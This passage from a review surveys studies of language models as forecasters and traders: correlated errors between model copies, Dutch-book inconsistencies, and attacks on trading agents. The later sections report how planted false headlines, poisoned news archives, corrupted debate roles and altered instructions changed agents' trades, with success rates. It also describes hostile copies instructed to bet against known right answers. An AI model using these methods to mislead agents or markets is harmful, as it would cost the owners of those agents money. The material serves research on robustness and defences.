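Language models' errors are also highly correlated when they forecast real events, though this correlation is harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

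Spiro measured error as the stated probability minus the outcome. Because all forecasters face the same outcome, their errors can be correlated even when their mistakes are independent. For example, if the right probability is always 0.5 and two forecasters each miss it by 20 points in independent random directions, their errors have a correlation of 0.86. The human forecasters on Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions, which limits how much of the models' error was unavoidable. By that standard, independent mistakes would have produced a correlation of no more than about 0.5. The rest of the correlation must come from mistakes the models shared, or from news that people had and none of the models did.

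A shared tendency to recommend buying can also correlate models' errors in stock trading. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American stocks between February and November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock, they unanimously recommended "Buy" at least 95% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to about 1.03 independent ones. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, but would have been right 64.9% of the time if the models' errors had been independent.

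Models that nearly always output "Buy" are bound to be wrong together whenever a stock falls, so the 0.96 mostly measures their tendency to recommend buying large technology stocks. Zhang also excluded every combination of stock and day for which at least one of the three models output "Hold". This left 189 of several thousand combinations and removed many possible disagreements.

### Ten copies in one market

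Begin and colleagues tested how correlated errors affect a market price. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, traded in LMSR markets on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The copies traded three times each, in random order, using the fixed betting rule described at the start, and carried their winnings forward over 50 questions.

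The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent traders. The market favoured the right answer 67.6% of the time, while a single copy answering alone was right 70.2% of the time. If ten traders with that accuracy had made independent errors, a majority vote would have been right about 90% of the time. More copies didn't help:

| Traders | Accuracy | Effective number |
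|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 67.6% | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0% | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0% | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6% | 1.48 |

The results support the claim that the ten-copy market does no better than one trader. They don't establish that it does worse, because the margins of error are up to six points and another run of the same market scored 70.4%.

When all the traders are copies of one model, the correlation between their errors would be 0 if each copy had the same 30% chance of error on every question, and 1 if every copy failed on the same 30% of questions and no others. A correlation of 0.70 means that the copies mostly give the same answers. Adding copies therefore identifies the model's usual answer more reliably, but that answer is about as accurate as a single reply.

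The copies also all saw the same question and had no private evidence, so they had no new information to exchange. In Maresca's markets, ten copies of GPT-5.2 each had their own data, and averaging their estimates would have cut the error by more than half. A market made up of copies of one model can be useful if the copies see different information and trade on it.

### Preference training

Begin and colleagues wanted to know which stage of training makes copies of a model so alike. After learning to predict text, a model usually trains on examples of good answers. In preference training, it then trains on pairs of answers and learns to make the preferred one more probable. Some developers publish the model from before and after this last step, so the two versions can be compared directly.

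| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained at Princeton | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Tulu results are the most informative because the Princeton model was close to guessing before preference training, and guesses are uncorrelated. Further training on problems with checkable answers barely changed the smaller Tulu model's correlation.

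Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 62%.

Begin and colleagues conclude that markets become more uniform as models become more aligned. Their evidence shows this for copies of one model, which preference training makes more consistent. They didn't compare different models before and after preference training, so their evidence doesn't show that the training makes models from different companies more alike.

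Higher correlation can also be worth accepting. Zhang gives a formula for how often a majority of three voters is right, if each has accuracy p and their errors have correlation ρ:

p(p + ρ(1 − p))(3 − 2p + ρ(2p − 1)) / (1 + ρ).

For the larger Tulu model, this gives 69% before preference training and 78% after. Under the same assumptions, even an unlimited number of copies from before the training would reach only about 71%, which is still lower than a single copy from after it.

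### Mixing models and roles

Begin and colleagues compared four small models from different developers and found that errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten different models with that lower correlation would provide as much information as 2.2 independent traders.

A market of two models gains less than that, because many pairs of traders are still copies of the same model. Begin and colleagues estimate that a mix of Llama and Qwen has about 2.3 effective traders, but they seem to count only pairs of different models. With five copies of each model and a typical correlation between the two, the effective number is about 1.9. They don't report the accuracy of such a market, so it is unclear how much mixing models would improve the price.

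Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, worked nearly as well, reducing the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy rose from 70.4% to 73.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Using a different temperature for each copy reduced the correlation by about as much, but accuracy was 66.0%.

Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best mix of larger models on 113 real forecasting questions from Metaculus. They scored all 101 ways to combine five forecasts drawn from five models, with no more than three from any one model. The best combination had two forecasts from a model specially trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

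Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model individually, but it was the hardest to replace. On a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0, the best team without Grok scored 1.7 points lower than the best team with it. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were similar enough that one could replace the other. The exact values are tentative because Aitchison and colleagues picked and scored the teams on the same questions and report no confidence intervals. Still, individual accuracy alone would have been a poor guide to which model to add.

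### Hostile traders

Traders who share blind spots could be easy to mislead. To test this, Begin and colleagues replaced some of the ten copies with hostile ones told to work out the right answer and bet against it. They also ran debates in which the copies gave their answers and reasons, read one another's, and answered again.

| Honest and hostile copies | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
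| 9 and 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 and 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 and 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 and 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better than the market when most copies were honest, but worse when most were hostile. Only the result for one honest copy among nine hostile ones is statistically clear. The market results reported for one hostile copy and for ten honest copies have identical values and margins of error, so one of the two may be mislabelled.

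In a market, unlike in a debate, traders who keep backing wrong answers lose their money and with it their influence. But the hostile copies also did not consistently reverse the honest answer. If they had, their errors would have had a correlation of about −0.70 with those of the honest copies, rather than the observed −0.33.

Begin and colleagues then had a program that knew the answers cancel a hostile trader's bet whenever the price of the right answer was above 0.65. With two honest and eight hostile copies, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2%. They describe this as hostile traders deterring themselves, but the models didn't decide which bets to skip. The program protected the price from hostile bets when it was right but not when it was wrong, which added information from the answer key. That would explain how a market with eight hostile traders did better than markets in which everyone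 was honest.

These results all come from small models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answering trivia questions chosen because people often get them wrong. Shared misconceptions probably make the correlations higher than they would be on other topics. The copies' stated confidence was also 90–100% almost regardless of accuracy, and the fixed formula turned that into large bets. A trader that could choose its own stake, or learn from the price, might behave differently.

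### Capability and similarity

Ross and colleagues measured similarity between trades instead of answers. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between a stock's price and its fair value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they fitted a line predicting its trades from the gap. They checked whether the trades' deviations from these lines were correlated between models.

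Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders. A pair's average capability explained 47% of the variation in similarity across the 21 pairs when capability was measured by users' votes in blind comparisons of chatbots, and 58% when it was measured by a test of knowledge and reasoning. Across all the models, averaging could not reduce the variance below a floor of 0.010, compared with 0.021 for one model. Averaging an unlimited number of such models would therefore reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

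These results should be read with caution because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and so aren't independent observations. Weak models may also look dissimilar because their replies are noisier. The remainders aren't necessarily mistakes, since two sensible traders might respond to analysts' views in the same way.

A rising correlation alone also doesn't establish the claim in the title, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. The floor is ρσ², and better models may have a smaller σ². If the correlation doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 while the variance falls from 0.03 to 0.01, the floor drops from 0.009 to 0.006. Ross and colleagues acknowledge both effects, but their panel shows only that the correlation rises.

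The much larger comparison by Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agree more often on wrong answers, even when they have different developers and architectures. They note that their measure doesn't account for some questions being harder or some wrong answers being closer to right. Strong models fail mostly on hard questions, where every model may choose the same plausible wrong answer.

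Kim and colleagues found slightly more agreement between models from the same company than between models from different companies, while Ross and colleagues found no significant effect. However, Ross and colleagues had little chance of detecting a small difference. They had only two models from each of four companies to choose from, so at most three of their 21 pairs could come from the same company.

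Choosing less capable models for variety can worsen results. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used language models to rank real CVs. Firms hired the best applicants when each used one of the latest models, even though these were more alike than models picked at random. Firms did worst when they all used the same model.

More capable models are more alike, but in the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues they also herded less. These results are compatible because herding is how far a model moves after seeing others' choices, while errors can be correlated even between models that never see each other's choices. A firm belief makes a model both harder to sway and more like other models with the same belief. Suppose a weak model gives a tempting wrong answer to a question 55% of the time, and a strong model gives it 95% of the time. Without seeing each other's answers,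 two weak models agree about half the time and two strong ones about 90% of the time. If these percentages also reflect the models' beliefs, changing the strong model's answer takes evidence with a likelihood ratio above 19, compared with only 1.2 for the weak model.

### A shared belief that is right, then wrong

In Ross and colleagues' asset market, the fair value moved from 100 to 120 and then to 90. The price followed it more closely as copies of one model replaced random traders.

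In markets with no random traders, the average gap between price and fair value was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models that traded more aggressively on a given gap kept prices closer to fair value, which is why Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, had the largest gap. Correlation helped here because all the copies of a model pushed the price in the right direction at once.

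The researchers then added eight pieces of commentary to every trader's prompt in every round. In the neutral version, ordinary remarks pointed in different directions, and every order still moved the price towards fair value. In the hostile version, all eight claimed that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high and told traders to use the lower figure.

With false commentary and no random traders, the average gap was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders alone. The share of orders that moved the price towards fair value fell from 100% to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

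The models could produce these percentages without trading at random, because the market may have been working efficiently from a wrong estimate of the stock's value. When the fair value is 120, a trader who accepts the commentary values the stock at between 84 and 96. If every trader accepts it, the price settles in that range. Traders buy when the price is below their estimate and sell when it is above, so about half of their orders happen to move the price towards 120.

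The experiment also doesn't separate the harm of false information from the harm of giving every trader the same false information. A useful comparison would give each trader different false commentary, overstating the asset's value to some and understating it to others. If the price then stayed close to fair value, the shared direction of the errors caused the damage in the original experiment.

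### Should a trader believe eight sources?

Whether the traders updated badly depends on how independent the eight comments were. Suppose a trader starts with odds of 10 to 1 that the displayed value is right, and each comment is twice as likely to appear if the value is too high as if it is right. Eight independent comments multiply the odds that the value is too high by 256, which raises the probability to 96%. If all eight repeat one source, the odds only double, and the probability is 17%.

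For cases between these extremes, *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a formula for sources with normally distributed errors, which is the formula for the effective number of forecasters with sources in place of traders. Eight sources with a correlation of 0.70 are worth about 1.4 independent sources, which in this example gives a probability of roughly 20%. A trader who counts eight related comments as independent evidence makes the same mistake as someone who counts ten copies of a model as ten independent opinions.

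Recent models can avoid this mistake when the prompt states how the sources are related. Shao and colleagues gave four models six reports, three from each of two sources, and the numbers needed to calculate the exact probability. Each report was right 65% of the time. The researchers then told the models to count each source only once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly and became less accurate. Their loss of accuracy almost exactly matched the error that the rule itself produces, so their answers without the instruction must have been nearly perfect. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent, but more accurate when each source's reports were identical.

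Ross and colleagues' traders had no such numbers, so they had to judge for themselves whether eight comments that agreed in every round were independent opinions or a single campaign. The market could not help them decide, because the stock never paid out and its price reflected only what the traders believed. It was therefore reasonable to trust the commentary to some degree.

The instruction to trade on the lower value makes the result even harder to interpret, because a model could doubt the claim and still sell as instructed. This would also fit the ranking of the three models, since Sonnet, the most capable, may have followed the instruction most reliably.

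Other research suggests that models can act on claims they identify as false when asked to check them. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, asked models to judge a proposed answer in one session and, in another, to solve the same problem with that answer supplied. On logic problems, models used 93–100% of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected in the judging session.

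Kawada and Kellis also measured how much weight models gave their own original view. A Bayesian adds new evidence to the full logarithm of the prior odds, which amounts to a weight of 1. On arithmetic problems, the models' weights were between 0.20 and 0.65. At a weight of 0.4, a model that favoured its own answer by 9 to 1 behaves as though the odds were only 2.4 to 1, even before it takes the outside claim into account. A trader with this fault would give up a correct valuation too easily, even if it judged the commentary's reliability perfectly.

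Researchers could test which explanation applies to the market by having each trader state a fair value before placing an order, removing the instruction about how to trade, and varying the number of comments from one to eight. They could also tell some traders that all the comments come from one source. A trader that updates well should then give eight comments the same weight as one, while a trader that is only following the crowd of commentators should sell as before.

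## Exploiting inconsistent or misled traders

Traders who share an error keep a price wrong, and anyone who knows about the error can profit from it. An agent's exploitability is how much an opponent who knows its habits can gain by trading against it. The opponent can profit when the agent states probabilities that contradict one another, errs in a predictable direction, or acts on false information the opponent has planted.

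Recent models still contradict themselves when researchers ask them related questions separately, but the contradictions vary in size about a hundredfold between models. False news changes many of the models' trades, but the number of changed trades is a poor predictor of the money lost.

### A profit whatever happens

Suppose a model will buy or sell contracts at its own stated probabilities. It gives candidate A a 0.40 chance of winning an election and candidate B a 0.35 chance, but when asked about "A or B" it gives 0.60. An opponent sells the model the two single contracts for a total of 0.75 and buys the combined one for 0.60. If A or B wins, the opponent pays out 1 on one contract and collects 1 on the combined contract. If someone else wins, no contract pays. Either way, the opponent keeps 0.15.

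A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the stated probabilities break the rules of probability. The opponent needs no opinion about the election, and researchers can look for Dutch books without waiting for the result.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure the largest guaranteed profit per contract traded, which is 0.15 / 3 = 0.05 in this example. This is also the smallest change to each probability that makes them consistent. The adjusted probabilities are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.65, and the first two add up to the third.

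Trading costs protect a slightly inconsistent model. The Kalshi fees described earlier would total about 0.05 for the three trades, leaving the opponent with 0.10.

### A profit on average

An opponent can profit from an overconfident model even when the model's probabilities are consistent. For example, a model might assign 0.95 to Yes and 0.05 to No on every question when only 80% of those events happen. An opponent who sells it Yes contracts at 0.95 loses 0.05 on the 80% that pay out and gains 0.95 on the rest, for an average profit of 0.15 per contract. In an LMSR market with b = 100, an opponent who moves the price from 0.95 to 0.80 makes an expected profit of about 14.

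An opponent who exploits a model's biased beliefs takes a risk and has to know about the bias first. If the model pays 0.95 for contracts on independent events that each have a true probability of 0.80, the opponent's average profit reaches twice its standard error after about 28 contracts. The opponent earns less when the model can see other people's prices. A model that can buy the same contract for 0.85 on an exchange overpays by only 0.05.

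### How often models contradict themselves

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether language models' forecasts followed ten rules of probability. They took questions from forecasting sites and news articles, had GPT-4o write logically related questions, and asked a model to forecast each one separately.

Their measure treats the forecasts as prices set by a logarithmic market maker and finds the largest profit an opponent could guarantee. Each trade moves the price, so the profit is limited. If a model gives an event a probability of p and its opposite q, the profit is

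−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Forecasts of 0.50 for an event and 0.60 for its negation give a profit of 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as their threshold for a violation. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but they give a profit of 0.057. The first of these implies a 0.11 chance that the event fails, while the second puts that chance at 0.01, and the logarithmic rule penalizes such large ratios.

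For five of the rules, the table gives the share of cases in which OpenAI's o1-mini broke the rule, and the correlation between violations and Brier scores across all the forecasters tested. Each cell gives the result for questions from forecasting sites, then for questions from news articles.

| Rule | Violations by o1-mini | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
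| Rewording a question changes nothing | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| An event is no likelier than something it implies | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Today's forecast equals the average forecast after learning another answer | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |

The last two rules concern updating most directly. A forecaster that breaks the last rule can predict which way its own forecast will move on average, which a Bayesian can never do. Of all the rules, violations of the second-to-last had the strongest connection with accuracy, and violations of the last had little.

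With all ten rules combined, the correlation with the Brier score was 0.62 for the site questions and 0.49 for the news questions. Errors on a general knowledge test predicted Brier scores almost as well, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Much of the link between consistency and accuracy may therefore come from general ability, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. A forecaster with no knowledge can also pass several of the checks by always answering 0.5.

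### Newer models

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 pairs of a stock and a date. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that these ranges can form, each in a separate session. The newest models were not the most consistent. The average guaranteed profit per contract was lowest for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, at 0.002, and highest for Mistral Small 3.2, at 0.199.

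An opponent could not make a steady profit from GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistent probabilities, because Kalshi charges fees of up to 0.0175 per contract. Fees would exceed the gain even on one of the worst contradictions that Andrews and Sarkar print, in which the model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.40 and 0.3833, but gave their combination 0.8167. That is 0.033 more than the sum of the two, and the fees on the three trades needed to exploit it would be about 0.044.

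More consistent models were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But Brier scores varied much less across the models than consistency did, ranging from 0.197 to 0.216.

Because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five repetitions, its contradictions weren't random noise. They almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions in one prompt. Filbry and colleagues had also found greater consistency among answers to questions asked within one conversation. Asking questions together probably also explains why most models did very well on two simple checks of consistency between outcomes of the same event in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the study behind Prophet Arena.

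Irrelevant remarks made the contradictions worse. Some, such as a note that a user's gut feeling was about 70%, increased the guaranteed profit up to tenfold. A model that moves every answer towards 70% will overprice both an event and its opposite. Anyone who can add text to what a trading agent reads may therefore be able to create contradictions as well as find them.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a reason why a claim's wording can affect the probability a model assigns to it. Suppose half the writers in a model's training text assert a claim and half deny it, and a writer's style matches their side 75% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.75 in one style and 0.25 in the other. By switching styles, an opponent can sell the model a contract on the claim at 0.75, buy it back at 0.25 and keep 0.50. More text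 of this kind wouldn't help, because the model already predicts it correctly. Developers train commercial models further, though, so the argument doesn't establish how large such contradictions are in a finished agent.

### Does removing contradictions improve forecasts?

Correcting inconsistent forecasts in this way always improves their combined accuracy. In the election example, replacing 0.40, 0.35 and 0.60 with 0.35, 0.30 and 0.65 lowers the total squared error of the three forecasts by 0.0075, whoever wins. But the forecast for candidate A gets worse if A wins. The improvement is guaranteed only for the whole group of related questions, and a forecasting tournament usually scores only one of them.

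Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer related questions, then adjusted its forecasts to remove the guaranteed profit a trader could make from inconsistencies between them. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules, and they weren't reliably more accurate.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, got better results by using the reasons behind the forecasts. They started with forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search on ForecastBench questions released from May to July 2026. The model's probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%. Part of this gap may arise because the model searched separately for each question and could have found different articles.

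The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read a group of related forecasts and the reasoning behind them, then revise the forecasts. The table compares this model with other methods.

| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained model that reads forecasts and reasoning | −9.3% |
| Averaging ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% |
| Smallest changes that remove the contradictions | −2.8% |
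| Trained model that reads only the forecasts | −2.7% |
| Untrained model that reconciles the forecasts | +4.0% |

The 9.3% can't be attributed to consistency alone, because the training also rewarded accuracy on past outcomes. The untrained model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts worse. A contradiction shows that at least one forecast is wrong, and the reasoning helps a trained model work out which one.

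Training a model to resist Dutch books has a similar weakness. Dragonevskiy trained small models against a program that bet on their contradictions. This cut the guaranteed profit from bets on a claim and its opposite about a hundredfold, but half the runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a calibration term fixed this in the smallest models. At 7 billion parameters, the model looked consistent partly because it was almost certain about most claims, so the opponent who profits from overconfidence can still exploit it.

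### Trading on a false headline

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three models 300 shares of a large company and a snapshot of its recent prices. Some snapshots included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold whenever the snapshot included the report, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, the models nearly always sold the whole position.

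The researchers also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold every time they were shown a fake press release from 2000 that had cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion within 16 minutes. When shown a false news tweet from 2013 and a false report of an explosion from 2023, DeepSeek and Gemini sold in 90–99% of cases. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 cases, and the reason in its output was usually that the news needed confirmation.

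Gemini's reaction to the 2013 tweet shows that tests using famous hoaxes can be misleading. When the tweet named Barack Obama, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases and often identified the hoax. When the researchers replaced his name with "the President", it sold in 96% of cases. Gemini had recalled the event rather than judged the claim, which would not help it against a new hoax.

### Changed trades and lost money

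In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) added subtly altered news to the archive of an agent that traded Bitcoin over 60 days in 2023. They also adjusted its instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence. False items made up 69% of what the agent retrieved, and 16 of its 60 decisions changed, but its return fell only slightly, from 23.5% to 22.3%. Three other methods of writing false news changed fewer decisions and raised the return to between 40% and 53%, so luck evidently strongly influenced these results.

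Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, measured how attacks affected trading decisions and, separately, portfolio value. They built a trading team from GPT-4.1 models with different roles and tested it on four large stocks and Bitcoin in early 2026. The table shows how often each kind of interference produced the trade the attacker wanted, counting only days when the team would otherwise have done something else. The last column shows the average effect of one attempt on a portfolio that began with $100,000.

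| What the attacker corrupted | Decisions changed | Effect on final capital |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the final decision-maker | 97.2% | −$43 |
| One side of an internal debate | 47.6% | −$60 |
| Social media posts | 26.9% | −$30 |
| News articles | 20.5% | +$4 |
| The trader's objective | 15.9% | +$40 |

Many changed decisions cost nothing because they didn't change what the portfolio held. For example, a buy order has no effect when the portfolio is already fully invested.

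Persistent false information did more damage. Without interference, a simpler team of three analysts who decided by majority vote earned returns 12.3 points higher than holding the assets would have. False articles or posts that encouraged buying erased this advantage. A team with a single decision-maker lost only 1.5–4.0 points, but its advantage had been just 5.4 points. The larger loss may partly reflect luck in the original returns, since five assets over three months provide little evidence of skill.

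A short attack can also be expensive. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which altering headlines on a single day cut annual returns by 3.7 percentage points on average and by up to 17.7.

### Which defences helped

Majority voting protected Na and colleagues' team only when the honest analysts agreed. False articles and posts that encouraged selling succeeded less than 2% of the time against a vote, compared with 6% and 21% against a single decision-maker. Those that encouraged buying succeeded 44% and 51% of the time against a vote, more often than against a single decision-maker. On 45% of the relevant days, at least one honest analyst already wanted to buy, so one misled analyst was enough to create a majority for buying.

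Checking against market history helped Liu and colleagues' agent. When it had a summary of recent prices and of what followed similar periods in the past, 11 of its decisions changed instead of 16.

Wang and Saxena tested defences in a simulated market with 400 agents that traded as the three models had. One fake headline pushed the price down by up to 9.6%, and the agents' owners lost 5.2% of their holdings compared with keeping their shares. The defences had different effects on the fall in price:

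- It was 0.1% when agents ignored news that no second source confirmed.
- It was 1.1% when a program froze all orders after a sudden drop, without consulting the model.
- It was 3.6% when a program limited each agent's position and stopped it from trading after a 3% loss.

The first result partly follows from the design, because the second source never repeated the false story. When the check against that source failed for half of the agents, 88% of the simulated markets still crashed. Automatic selling after a 3% loss was harmful because each wave of sales triggered the next. The price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs with this rule.

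### Bad updating or misplaced trust?

A sale doesn't show that a model believed the headline. Suppose a share costs 100 and would lose 20% of its value if the headline were true. A trader who thinks there is a 10% chance that it's true values the share at 98 and should sell. If the price has already fallen to 94, selling makes sense only if the trader puts that chance above 30%. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in both situations. They may have found the headline credible, expected a bigger fall, or never compared the price with what the share was now worth.

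Trust matters, since Luna avoided two hoaxes by asking for confirmation, but Wang and Saxena's simulation suggests that it explains less of the loss than one might expect. When the bad news was true and the company lost 8% of its value, the 400 agents still left their owners 4.2–5.9 points worse off than if the agents had held their shares, about as much as they lost on the fake headline. Most of the damage came from selling everything at once into a falling market, which would have been a mistake even if their beliefs had been perfect.

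None of these experiments recorded the model's probability before and after the false report, so they can't measure how much of the remaining loss comes from faulty updating. Researchers could tell the model how often a source has been right, ask for its probability before and after the source's report, and then let it trade. A model that overreacts even with this number is updating incorrectly, while one that overreacts only without it is overestimating the source's reliability.

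### Opponents that learn

Real opponents would also study an agent and adapt to it. Liu and colleagues' test with false news comes closest to this, because their program tracked which kinds of alteration had changed the agent's decisions and used those more often. It changed 16 of 60 decisions with this feedback and 13 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The program also earned nothing, so the result doesn't show what an adaptive opponent could gain.

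Dragonevskiy replaced the betting program with one that learned to find profitable contradictions. It found them in small models, but it was part of their training rather than a rival in a market. Other experiments have shown only parts of this process. Begin and colleagues' hostile traders followed a fixed instruction. Gemini 3 Flash learned to predict simpler models but took no money from them. Galanis didn't test whether his more profitable models had identified their rivals' habits.

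A small minority of hostile agents may also be enough to collapse a market. In Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues' *WolfSociety* (2026), a simulated market of 2,000 agents had an even chance of collapse when about 44 of them spread harmful information and traded on it.

Researchers could measure how much an opponent gains by adapting to a model by having an adaptive opponent trade against it for hundreds of rounds, then comparing that opponent's profit with the profit of one whose strategy never changes. The model should also keep records of its results against each trader. If it always loses to the same trader, it can then stop trading with that trader, even without finding out which of its beliefs was wrong.
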